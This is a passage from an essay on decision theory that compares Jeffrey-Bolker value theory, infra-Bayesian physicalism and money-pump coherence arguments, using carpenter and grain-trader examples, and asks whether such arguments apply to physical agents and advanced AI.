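Demski's alternative dates from the 1960s. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed it and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. In their theory, probability and value both attach to propositions, such as "my friend comes to dinner". If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

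The value of "A or B" is therefore an average of the values of A and B, weighted by how likely each proposition is if one of them is true.

In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) illustrates the rule with a refreshing swim with friends. Suppose the carpenter gives a 45% probability to swimming without cramp, which she values at 10, and a 5% probability to swimming and getting cramp, which she values at −20. The swim is then worth (0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 20)/0.5 = 7. The −20 is itself an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. If drowning is worth −1,010, surviving the cramp is worth −10, and one cramp in a hundred is fatal, the average is −20.

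Bolker assumed that every proposition that might be true splits into more specific ones, without end, so none is specific enough to describe a whole world. Mathematicians call such a system of propositions atomless. The carpenter can therefore value a swim without first valuing every possible universe in which she swims. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the value of anything depends on what she thinks it may lead to. In the theories it was meant to replace, some things are outcomes, with a value of their own, and everything else gets its value from them.

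The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out Bolker's conditions. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, much as in the VNM theorem, and must satisfy two further axioms, Averaging and Impartiality. Averaging requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when A and B exclude each other. Impartiality concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose the carpenter is indifferent between A and B, and C is something better that excludes them both. If A were less likely than B, she would prefer "A or C" to "B or C", because it gives C a greater share of the chance. If she is indifferent between those as well, A and B must be equally likely. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whichever C she uses. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom was "there because we need it".

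Bolker's theory needs neither the VNM independence axiom nor arbitrary gambles. The carpenter has to rank only propositions that she thinks could be true, with the probabilities she already gives them. Broome points out that other theories require people to rank gambles they know to be impossible, such as one in which a coin landing heads causes fine weather tomorrow.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) argues that this makes the theory a better starting point for embedded agents. An agent that is part of the world should be able to have beliefs about everything it can think of, including its own actions, and it shouldn't have to rank things it considers impossible. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which remains standard in economics, meets neither requirement. It treats an act as a function from states of the world to consequences, so the agent has no probabilities for its own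 acts. The agent must also rank every such function, even those it considers impossible, such as one that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin toss.

Jeffrey's theory suits Emmy better, but it doesn't help the five-and-ten agent. Bolker's axioms leave propositions of zero probability out of the ranking, so taking the five is unranked instead of having an undefined value. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* doesn't claim to solve every problem of embedded agency, and one of its authors thinks the framework needs additions to represent how an agent comes to see itself as in control of something.

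The theory also demands far too much of a carpenter. She must rank infinitely many propositions and give logically equivalent ones the same value, so she would already need to know the remote digits of π. Jeffrey and Bolker removed the need for a complete, outside description of the universe, but their theory still requires unbounded computation. Demski preferred a version based on logical induction, which has no utility function, only estimates that the agent keeps adjusting.

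### A button that can wait

Demski also argues against the claim that utility is computable. Suppose an agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whenever that happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that computes the utility of a history would have to search the days for a press. If there is no press, it will search forever, because no finite number of days shows that the button is never pressed. This simple preference therefore has no computable utility function over complete histories.

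An agent that values propositions can make decisions without a complete description of its universe. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to pressing on the second, 1/16 to pressing on the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. Its situation is worth 0 at the start. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and the value falls to about −3.3. After two days, the probability is 1/5 and the value is −6. Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses at once, and it never has to evaluate an infinite history.

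Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, disagreed in a review of the essay. She changed the example so that someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. The agent can compute the probability of a press on any given day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. The value of the agent's situation depends on this constant, so moving from worlds to propositions does not make that value computable.

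Kosoy also doubted that anyone needs such preferences, because they can leave an agent with no best plan. For example, suppose the reward for pressing the button rises a little with each day of delay, but never pressing it still gives the worst result, −10. Pressing a day later is then always better than pressing today, but an agent that always waits gets the worst result. Demski answered that he did not want to rule out any human preferences in advance, and that an agent could aim to limit its losses when no plan is best. He had already conceded that an agent based on logical induction might put off pressing the button forever in cases like this, while always believing that it would eventually press it.

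The physical-outcome model doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute. Someone can hold that agents have utility functions over physical histories without holding that those functions are computable. Demski later said he had combined several separate points into a false dichotomy. His objection about the carpenter's vocabulary applies either way.

### One set of preferences, two sets of beliefs

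In the VNM theorem, preferences determine utilities up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. Bolker's theory does without arbitrary gambles, so preferences determine much less. An observer who knew all the carpenter's preferences might still not know what she believes or how much she wants anything.

Suppose her friend will either come to dinner or not, and the carpenter can phone to remind her. These two descriptions of the carpenter give exactly the same preferences:

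| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the friend comes | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Probability that she doesn't | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value if she comes | 1 | 2/3 |
| Value if she doesn't | −1 | −2 |
| Probability that she comes, given a call | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| Probability that she comes, given no call | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Value of calling | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Value of not calling | −0.2 | −0.22 |

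The first description also gives the carpenter an even chance of calling, and the second gives a 55% chance. In both descriptions she phones, but her beliefs about her friend and her stakes differ. In the first, she thinks her friend is as likely to come as not, and she has as much to gain as to lose. In the second, she is fairly confident that her friend will come, but she would be much more upset if the friend didn't.

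The second description comes from the first by a general rule. For any numbers a, b, c and d that meet the conditions below, the new probabilities and values are

P′ = P × (cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d).

Both ad − bc and, for every proposition in the ranking, cV + d must be positive. For the new probabilities to add up to 1, cV + d must equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true. The table uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1.

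*Probability is Real and Value is Complex*, another essay by Demski, explains the rule with a picture. Each proposition is an arrow that goes P to the right and P × V up, so its slope is V. When two propositions exclude each other, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows, which is the averaging rule in another form. Stretching, tilting or rotating the picture keeps the sums correct. It also preserves the order of the slopes, which is all that preferences reveal, as long as it doesn't flip the picture over or push any arrow past the vertical. Setting c = 0 and d = 1 gives back the usual freedom to choose a zero point and a unit.

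Such a change can create a correlation between an agent's choice and a fact that the choice doesn't affect. In Demski's example, a traveller at a fork thinks she is equally likely to be in Left World or Right World, whichever path she takes. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). She goes left. After a 30-degree rotation she still goes left, but her probability of being in Left World is now about 25% if she goes left and 69% if she goes right. Demski found this correlation weird but thought it followed from the axioms.

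The carpenter's preferences still determine which of two equally good things she thinks more likely, because the rule multiplies the probabilities of equally valued propositions by the same amount. They don't determine this when one thing is good and the other is bad. The problem disappears if her values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because cV + d would then be negative for some proposition unless c were zero.

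Many economists want to infer beliefs from choices alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be why they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is right not to give a unique answer about what the agent believes. If a unique answer is needed, he would add the agent's own judgements of which propositions are more likely. Richard Bradley gets one by having the agent also rank conditional propositions, such as "if I phone, she will come". Both remedies require more information about the agent than its ranking of ordinary propositions. The carpenter's extra information may be easy to get, since someone can ask her how likely her friend is to come.

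### Keeping the utility function in everyday terms

In the discussion of Demski's 2020 essay, Kosoy proposed a smaller repair. She agreed that the carpenter's utility function shouldn't take microscopic physics as input, but saw no need to give up the function. In her view, it can depend on the universe as described in whatever ontology the carpenter's values use, which includes tables and people. Learning physics gives the carpenter a finer model of how these things change. She might learn from chemistry, for example, that oily rags can catch fire on their own and burn down the workshop. This would change her forecast for the tables but not what she values. She therefore doesn't have to translate her utility function into a new theory, as de Blanc's agent in the corridor did.

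The everyday ontology doesn't have to be simple. Kosoy said that if she cares about people, her utility function comes with a model of what a person is, and this model may have many adjustable parameters and a fuzzy boundary. She didn't claim that anyone could write the model down.

Demski worried that an agent of this kind would be too cautious. It has to allow for every microscopic arrangement compatible with the tables it sees, and if it has no probabilities for them, it might refuse to run any unusual experiment in case it ended the world. Kosoy replied that the agent also considers more detailed hypotheses, which specify how microscopic things behave.

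Demski also objected that people don't stay within one ontology. An economist may describe a dinner party in terms of each guest's pleasure, and a hippie in terms of good and bad energy. Someone drawn to both descriptions can't simply mix them, because they are about different things. Reconciling them takes philosophical work, and Demski saw no reason to assume that this work ever ends in a fixed list of things to value. Kosoy thought this was a fact about people and not about ideal agents. In her view, human preferences are only partly coherent, and she would model them as changing over time.

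Demski's point is more serious for the carpenter. Kosoy's repair works well as long as she cares only about things like tables and friends. If she comes to care about something her old vocabulary couldn't express, either her utility function was never complete or it has been replaced, and her earlier preferences needn't determine the new one.

### Which computations the universe runs

Kosoy later went further with infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which value depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. A given program has the same output whether the world consists of fields, strings or cells in a grid, so a utility function over computations can keep the same inputs when physical theories change. If a friend's mind is a computation, the carpenter can value it without knowing what physically runs it.

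The theory then needs a criterion for when a piece of matter is running a program. It uses the bridge transform, which starts with a hypothesis about how physical states relate to the outputs of programs. For example, a program might output 0 or 1, and the hypothesis might be that a lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. If the lamp is on, an output of 0 would contradict the hypothesis. The lamp's state depends on the output, so the universe counts as running the program. If the hypothesis is instead that the lamp is on whatever the output, either output is consistent with it, so the lamp is no evidence that the program is running. The bridge transform applies this test to all programs together.

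The test can establish that a computation must be running, but it cannot rule out that others are running. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by the worst one. If it wanted a program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program ran anyway, whatever the agent did. The theory therefore allows only utility functions that never decrease when the universe runs more computations.

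Kosoy names this monotonicity restriction as the theory's main caveat, and it rules out some very common preferences. For example, the carpenter would rather a friend be unconscious than in agony. Under the theory, she can prefer a happy friend to one in agony, but she can't rank the agony below no experience at all. The theory also handles preferences about friends better than preferences about tables, because a simulation of a table might run all the relevant computations and still be useless to her as a table.

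### Values that refer to nothing

All of this assumes that the things the carpenter cares about exist. Later in 2020, John Wentworth, another researcher on agency, described what he called the pointers problem. People's values are functions of variables in their own models of the world, including variables they infer but never observe, and these variables may not correspond to anything outside the model.

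Suppose the carpenter sets out food every evening to please the spirits of her ancestors. She wants them to be pleased, not merely to believe that they are, and she would be angry to learn that someone had been faking the signs. In this she differs from the agents that used the delusion box. But if there are no spirits, no arrangement of quantum fields pleases them. A utility function over physical outcomes that depended on whether the spirits were pleased would give every world the same score on this point. We would predict from it that she doesn't bother with the food, but she sets it out every evening.

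A theorist could preserve the prediction in ordinary cases by giving her a utility for plates of food on the doorstep, but that utility wouldn't explain why she switches to flowers when a priest tells her that the spirits now prefer them. The switch is predictable if she instead values the truth of the proposition "my ancestors are pleased". Jeffrey's theory can represent this value, because she gives the proposition some probability and ranks it highly. But a helper who knows there are no spirits can't learn from the theory what would count as satisfying her.

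### Which proposals keep the model

Kosoy's everyday utility function amends the physical-outcome model. The carpenter's utility still depends on what happens to physical things, such as tables and friends, but she no longer needs a complete description of the universe. Her vocabulary must be stable and refer to real things, so the amended model works for tables but not for spirits.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism still defines utility over facts about the universe, specifically which computations it runs and what their results are. Two universes with different physics therefore have the same value if their computations and results are the same. These facts are not physical outcomes in the model's sense, although the agent's choices still have physical effects.

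Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is compatible with the model. An agent that has probabilities and utilities for complete worlds can calculate the value of every proposition by averaging, so an agent that fits the model can also fit the theory. But the theory doesn't require every agent to fit the model. It may be possible to construct worlds from complete, consistent sets of propositions, but these would be complete descriptions in the carpenter's vocabulary, some of which include spirits, rather than states of the fields. Demski's version based on logical induction also drops the utility function.

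The easiest way to identify what the carpenter's behaviour is aimed at is to ask how it would change if she learned something new. If she found out that her dinner guest was an impostor, she would stop pouring the wine, so she cares about her friend and not just the sight of her. Learning quantum field theory wouldn't make her stop, because a description in terms of fields plays no part in what she wants, even though her friend is made of fields. Such a description is also far more complicated than it needs to be, since "she wants her friend to come to dinner" is enough to predict the phone call.

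Jeffrey's theory assumes that the agent is consistent and doesn't show that she is. It is also compatible with more than one account of how she decides. One participant in the discussion of Demski's essay reported that he imagines outcomes and judges separately how likely and how good they are, roughly as the VNM picture suggests. Another looked for this separation in his own choice between a video game, work and the piano, and found that he only pictured what each would be like. Demski pointed out that Savage himself applied his theory to "small worlds", such as deciding whether to break one more egg into an omelette. A person who thinks in small worlds has to extend them when something new matters and keep them consistent with one another, and Demski thought the result would look much like Jeffrey's theory. Such a person does represent and compare outcomes, but they are rough descriptions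 of an omelette or a dinner, to which she adds detail only when she needs it.

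## A trader who must not be exploited: do consistency arguments reach physical agents?

Jeffrey's theory requires the carpenter's preferences to be consistent but gives her no reason to make them so. The usual reason is that an inconsistent agent is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. If only agents that obey the VNM axioms are safe from money pumps, and physical agents must avoid them, then physical agents should have utility functions. To test this argument, suppose a grain trader meets a bookmaker who knows her preferences and wants her money.

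### Pumps for transitivity and independence

The trader owns a tonne of wheat and has $100. She prefers barley to wheat, oats to barley and wheat to oats, and she will pay $1 to exchange any of them for the one she prefers. The bookmaker gives her barley for her wheat and $1, then oats for the barley and $1, then wheat for the oats and $1. She now has a tonne of wheat and $97. After 33 rounds, she has the wheat and $1.

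Her preferences violate transitivity. A commenter on Demski's first post described a similar money pump for violations of independence. Suppose the trader prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Many people have these preferences. Independence requires her to rank both pairs in the same order, because each gamble in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option from the first.

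She starts with a ticket that has a 25% chance of winning $3,000. For a cent, the bookmaker exchanges it for a 20% chance of $4,000, which he runs in two stages. The first stage is a draw that she has a 25% chance of winning, and if she wins it, the second stage gives her an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the second stage, he offers her a certain $3,000 instead for another cent, and she accepts. She ends up with what her original ticket would have paid on the same draw, minus one cent if she loses the draw or two if she wins it.

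Demski had graded the axioms by what goes wrong when an agent violates them. Transitivity got the highest grade because violating it leaves the agent worse off. He gave independence the middle grade, for principles whose violation merely seems irrational, though he suspected that someone could find a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. He gave the lowest grade to "structural" axioms, which people assume because they can't complete a proof without them. These included continuity and completeness, though later in the same post he moved completeness to the middle grade.

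According to *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023), there is still no true money pump against a trader who violates continuity. Suppose the trader won't accept any risk of ruin, however small, in exchange for a bigger profit. The bookmaker can charge her a cent to remove a risk of ruin, whether that risk is 10% or one in a billion. She gets safety from that risk for her cent, so she doesn't suffer a certain loss, even if paying may look foolish.

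### A bookmaker with imaginary money

In a sequel, *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski tried to derive as much of decision theory as he could from arguments of this kind. His agent ranks propositions, as in Jeffrey's theory. The bookmaker introduces money and contracts that pay out if a given proposition is true. The bookmaker gives the agent something to start with, then makes a series of offers, each of which the agent can refuse and keep what it has. Finally, the bookmaker checks whether some of the propositions are true and pays out on the contracts. A generalized Dutch book is a strategy for the bookmaker that never leaves the agent better off than if it had refused every trade, and in at least one case leaves it worse off.

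One of the pumps supports Jeffrey's averaging rule. Suppose the trader has a sack of wheat, which she likes at least as much as barley, but she would rather have a sealed sack that contains one or the other. She pays a cent for the sealed sack and opens it. She now has a cent less and either wheat or barley, and either outcome is worse than what she started with.

Demski proved that there is no generalized Dutch book against an agent if and only if its preferences are transitive, its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and its values obey the expected-utility formula. The resulting theory is very close to Jeffrey's, except that probabilities and utilities may be infinitely small or infinitely large, because no pump rules this out. Demski had hoped for something further from the standard theory and admitted that the result gave some support to Garrabrant's doubts.

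The proof also shows that the agent must give every possible proposition a probability above zero. Otherwise the bookmaker could get the agent to give up for free a ticket that pays a dollar if the proposition is true. This requirement would prevent the five-and-ten agent from dividing by zero, but it wouldn't stop the other version of that agent from proving the wrong conditional.

The argument assumes that more money is always better, and that adding the same amount to every option never changes a choice. It assumes that the agent would pay some small amount to satisfy any strict preference, and that a large enough payment outweighs any preference. It also assumes that the value of a contract doesn't depend on how rich the agent is or which other contracts it holds. Real money doesn't work this way, since someone who has already made ninety-nine risky bets may be less keen on another. Demski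 showed that these assumptions don't restrict how the agent ranks propositions, but the proof relies on letting money come in infinite and infinitesimal amounts.

He also required the agent to choose something from every set of offers and treated this as a decent justification for completeness. If the agent is indifferent, the bookmaker chooses for it.

Demski worried that slightly different definitions might have produced a different decision theory. But he suggested that consistency might be "contagious". If an agent cares about one thing more or less independently of everything else, as people often do about money, trades involving it could expose inconsistencies in all the agent's other preferences.

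### What a physical trader may lack

Money-pump arguments require a fixed list of outcomes. If wheat on Friday counts as a different outcome from wheat on Monday, the grain trades needn't be a loss. The argument therefore fails unless we limit what counts as an outcome.

One possible repair is to use the setting of Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), in which nothing happens by chance and agents value only the state of the world at some final time. In this setting, a trader's enjoyment of the oats along the way can't justify her losses. But the setting also excludes the diner who pays to be hungry again. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) instead allows utility to depend on the agent's actions as well as their results. It argues that agents with preferences about their own actions could in theory compete with one that cares only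 about profit, for example in finance.

The bookmaker also has to be able to deliver what he offers. Nobody can exchange one history of the universe for another the way a merchant exchanges wheat for oats. Demski's bookmaker can do the equivalent because he stands outside the agent's world and can swap any proposition for any other. The argument therefore fails for whole physical histories, which often serve as the outcomes in the physical-outcome model. It still works for goods that someone can trade, but only relative to that trader. A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* makes this qualification, saying that if you can't pump resources out of a system, he would call it agent-like only "with respect to you".

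The argument also assumes that computation uses no resources. Bales cites work arguing that no feasible computation can maximize expected utility over sufficiently detailed descriptions of the world, or even behave as if it did. A trader can make the calculation feasible by grouping outcomes into a few rough categories, but this ignores differences that might matter. The argument is therefore weaker for a physical trader, who can at best approximate an ideal expected utility maximizer.

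A money pump can't take more from an agent than the agent will pay to satisfy its preferences, so it matters when those payments are small. Suppose the trader would pay only 40 cents for each exchange of grain, and carting the grain costs the bookmaker 50 cents. He would lose money on every exchange, so he has no reason to exploit her, and her preferences can stay cyclic indefinitely at no cost to her. The argument therefore shows only that large inconsistencies are expensive.

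A money pump takes time, and it works only if the trader's preferences stay the same while it runs. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out in 2019 that coherence in the VNM setting is a property of an agent's preferences at a single moment. If the trader stopped liking barley on Tuesday and oats on Wednesday, she was never inconsistent. Demski noticed the related problem that his agent has to "forget" its earlier choices and consider only the current offer, whereas a real trader would eventually notice that she kept getting her own wheat back. He also mentions a theory of John Quiggin's in which the bookmaker must leave all earlier offers open, which is enough to block the money-pump argument for transitivity.

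The trader can escape the simple pump by thinking ahead, without changing her preferences. If she knows about all three trades in advance, she can see that accepting oats will lead her to buy back the wheat. She prefers barley to wheat, so she stops at barley.

The bookmaker can repair the pump by changing the order of his offers. The trader has her wheat, and he announces three offers in advance:

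- She can pay him a dollar to go away, and keep the wheat.
- If she refuses, he will offer her oats for the wheat.
- If she refuses again, he will offer her barley for the wheat.

She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take the barley, because she prefers it to wheat. At the offer before that she would be choosing between oats now and barley later, so she would take the oats. At the start she is therefore choosing between wheat minus a dollar and oats, and she pays the dollar. She could have kept her wheat for free by refusing all three offers. This pump works because she plans ahead, but it still requires her preferences to stay fixed while she plans.

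Finally, Bales argues that an agent gains nothing from being safe against trades that nobody will propose. An exploiter would need to know the agent's preferences, have the goods and want to take advantage. Someone like that usually has easier methods, such as fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, and obeying the axioms doesn't protect the agent against those.

However, an agent can waste resources without a bookmaker. Suppose the trader is deciding which grain to buy. She starts with wheat as her default, switches to barley when she thinks of it, then to oats, then back to wheat, and starts over. She never makes a trade, but she uses up the time she had for thinking. This version of the argument suits a physical agent much better, because it relies on the fact that computation uses up resources. It is also weaker, since a trader who gives herself five minutes and buys whatever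 she is thinking of at the end loses very little.

### How logical induction repaired the argument for beliefs

Logical Induction shows that an exploitation argument can work without assuming that computation takes no resources. It replaces the bookmaker with a large number of traders, which are programs that must run reasonably fast. Every day the reasoner sets prices for tickets that each pay a dollar if a particular mathematical statement is true, and the programs buy and sell at those prices. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually works out which statements are true. A program exploits the reasoner if it can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

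Suppose each ticket in a series pays a dollar if a particular remote digit of π is 7. If the reasoner always sets the price at 20 cents, a very simple program can exploit it by selling tickets. About one ticket in ten pays out, so the program gains about 10 cents per ticket forever. At a price of 10 cents, a program could profit only by quickly finding a pattern in the digits, and as far as anyone knows there isn't one. The reasoner can therefore be safe from exploitation without knowing the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that achieves this for all mathematical statements and all sufficiently fast programs. It simulates more and more of the programs and sets prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit. The algorithm is extremely slow, but each day's calculation is finite.

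The repaired argument requires less of a reasoner than the original. A reasoner can set a thousand foolish prices and still meet the condition, as long as its total losses don't grow without limit. The condition therefore applies to the long run and doesn't determine what the reasoner should believe today.

A similar repair for choices faces two obstacles. If the trader keeps her wheat, nobody finds out what would have happened if she had bought oats, and her decision also affects which offers she gets next. By contrast, a digit of π is the same whatever price the reasoner sets, and the theorem prover may eventually reveal it.

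One proposal in later discussions of utility functions borrows only an idea about prediction from markets. In a good market, today's price equals the expected value of tomorrow's price. Similarly, if an agent can predict that it will want something in the future, it should already want it. This would make the trader's preferences more stable over time, but it would not determine what those preferences are about.

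### A trader who can't compare two things

Demski justified completeness by forcing the agent to choose, and it has become the most disputed of the four axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that none of the usually cited theorems shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. The VNM theorem isn't about exploitation. Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs but not preferences. The results Demski used in *Complete Class* assume complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps do concern exploitation, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent handles a series of offers.

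A commenter replied with a theorem about a function that gives the price an agent would pay to move from any world to any other. If no circular series of moves has a positive total price, the agent can't have cyclic preferences. The commenter acknowledged that he had assumed completeness by giving every move a price. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it rules out only cycles, and the VNM theorem needs more than that.

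Completeness excludes what Thornley calls preferential gaps. Suppose the trader can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap. When she has to choose, she will pick one, but this doesn't show that she values them equally.

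Calling every case without a strict preference "indifference" makes transitivity the doubtful axiom instead, as Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in the comments on Demski's first post. The trader would be indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg with a dollar, but she would still prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

The money pump for completeness relies on this gap. The trader starts with the egg and a dollar. The bookmaker offers her the album for both, and she has no objection, so she trades. He then offers her the egg alone for the album. If she has no objection to that either and trades again, she has lost a dollar.

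But she doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. She hasn't lost anything by her own standards, and no money pump for completeness works against her.

Thornley also showed that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming, and that she can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose she turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. If she likes B less than A, the policy requires her to take C. This would go against her preferences only if she liked C less than B. But then she would like both B and C less than A, and she wouldn't have turned A down, because she saw them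 coming.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extended this result to decisions that involve chance. He requires only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. His agent considers whole plans. At each point it picks an acceptable plan that it didn't previously consider worse than another acceptable plan. Petersen proved that such an agent never ends up following a plan when it could have followed one it strictly preferred.

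A trader who follows these rules must remember her past trades. Imagine two traders with the same tastes, each holding a wedding album. One gave up an egg and a dollar for hers, and the other inherited hers. If someone offers each of them a plain egg for the album, the first must refuse, but the second is free to accept. If the second does accept, no utility function over their current possessions can predict both responses, because the traders have the same possessions and the same offer.

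This also raises the worry that the gaps close over time. The trader who refuses the egg acts as if she preferred the album to it, and after enough refusals she might behave as if she had a complete ranking. Petersen argued that this doesn't happen if she knows from the start which offers she may face, because she was free to choose any of several plans. Unexpected new options can close some gaps, but not all of them. For example, if all her options are eggs or albums, and she can compare any two eggs or any two albums but never an egg with an album, then her choice between the best egg and the best album stays open however many offers she gets. (This result assumes that chance plays no part in the decision.)

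John Wentworth objected that Petersen had only moved the problem to the start, because once the agent has chosen a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. After it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will eat the hay, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Both are right, because a utility function may describe the mule's walk once it has started and still not help predict which way it will set off.

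### Whether subagents would sign a contract

Wentworth once argued the other side. In *Why Subagents?* (2019) he described an agent that will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for a pepperoni. Nobody can exploit this agent, even though no utility function over toppings describes it. He suggested treating such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) showed more generally that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms replaces the single expected utility with a set of them.

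Four years later, Wentworth retracted his claim. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that the subagents would do better by signing a contract. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive three offers to trade it for another. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. So John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni. They can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

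The contract requires each to give up one veto. John lets mushroom become anchovy, and David lets anchovy become pepperoni. If one kind of exchange would happen more often than the other, they can balance the two by making one of the promises depend on a random draw. Suppose they start with a cheese pizza and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The balance is then exact if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of 7/9:

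| Final pizza | David's utility | John's utility | Chance with vetoes | Chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract turns some of the mushroom pizzas into pepperoni and changes nothing else, so both John and David expect to be better off when they sign. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such a gap has an incentive to keep closing gaps until it is a utility maximizer. They admit that John and David are oddly inconsistent, since the two plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. John and David also need to agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no probability that suits them both.

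Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, which judges each trade separately, and not from the gaps. This seems right about pumps. If John and David considered whole plans, as Petersen's agent does, they wouldn't choose a plan if both thought another available plan was better. They could act exactly as the contract says without agreeing on how anchovy compares with mushroom.

The contract argument still matters for a physical system that can't plan each trade, if the system, its designer or a selection process can change its rules. Such a system has a reason to close some of its gaps. It also needs some way to enforce the contract, because David will want his veto back once they have an anchovy pizza and are offered pepperoni.

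Another reply to Petersen is that anyone who can build his kind of agent can more simply build an equally capable one with complete preferences. This may be a good prediction about engineers who want a simple design, but it's less convincing for evolution and training, which don't start by writing down a set of preferences.

### Pressure towards consistency

Johan Gustafsson gave the most thorough defence of money pumps in a 2022 book. He argues that rationality requires each of the VNM axioms, using pumps that are meant to work even when the agent knows every offer in advance. Bales interprets the pump for continuity as not guaranteeing a loss. Thornley points out that Gustafsson assumes completeness in his pumps for the other three axioms, so a trader with gaps in her preferences can resist them too. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) discusses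 a rule for when a person with such gaps must prefer one gamble to another.

Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, physical agents may not be rational in his sense. The philosopher Bales asks whether we should expect advanced AI systems to be. The argument for this is that developers will put enormous effort into making these systems competent, and exploitable systems are less competent. Bales thinks full immunity would probably take more effort than it is worth. The same effort could go into teaching a system about finance, which might protect its money better. More intelligent agents may also be harder to make consistent, because they draw finer distinctions and so have more preferences that can conflict. Companies survive in highly competitive markets even though majority votes can make their boards' preferences cyclic.

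Bales is more sympathetic than Thornley to the money pump for completeness. He wants only to predict behaviour, not to say how a system really decides, and he suspects that the pump works for that purpose, though he doesn't argue for this in detail. Thornley's policy is a good reason to doubt it, because a trader who remembers what she turned down behaves differently from one who doesn't.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, defends a weaker claim. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she replies to Rohin Shah and others who deny that these arguments give any reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals consistently. She sees the arguments as evidence of a force in that direction, but not a guarantee. Bales similarly expects AI systems to come closer to maximizing expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations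 they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

This is a much more plausible claim about physical agents, but the pressure to become consistent doesn't determine which consistent preferences the agent ends up with. Suppose the grain trader realizes her preferences are cyclic and wants to hand her business to a clerk who can't be pumped. The clerk must lack at least one of her three preferences. If he prefers oats to wheat, he will pay a dollar to exchange her wheat for oats, which she considers worse. She would have a similar complaint about a clerk who reversed either of her other preferences, so her present preferences don't settle which clerk to choose. Bales describes this problem for an AI system that trains its own successor.

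### What the trader's consistency is about

Money pumps give us a reason to expect a trader to have fairly consistent preferences about things she often trades, when the stakes are larger than the cost of trading. These preferences are about grain and money. Nobody can sell her a different history of the universe, so money pumps give her no reason to have consistent preferences about such histories, or any preferences about them at all.

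If the trader's preferences about grain are complete and stable, a short list of prices predicts her trades very well. Utility functions succeed in this case. If her preferences have gaps, an observer also needs to know which offers she has turned down, and a description of her policy may be simpler than any utility function that takes her whole history as input.

We can infer almost nothing about an agent's mechanism from the fact that it can't be money-pumped. An automatic kiosk that exchanges dollars, euros and pounds can't be pumped if its owner sets the rates so that no round trip makes a profit for the customer. The kiosk looks up these rates in a table and doesn't represent or compare any outcomes. It also recognizes banknotes by a few printed features, so a forger who can reproduce them can empty it even though its rates are consistent.

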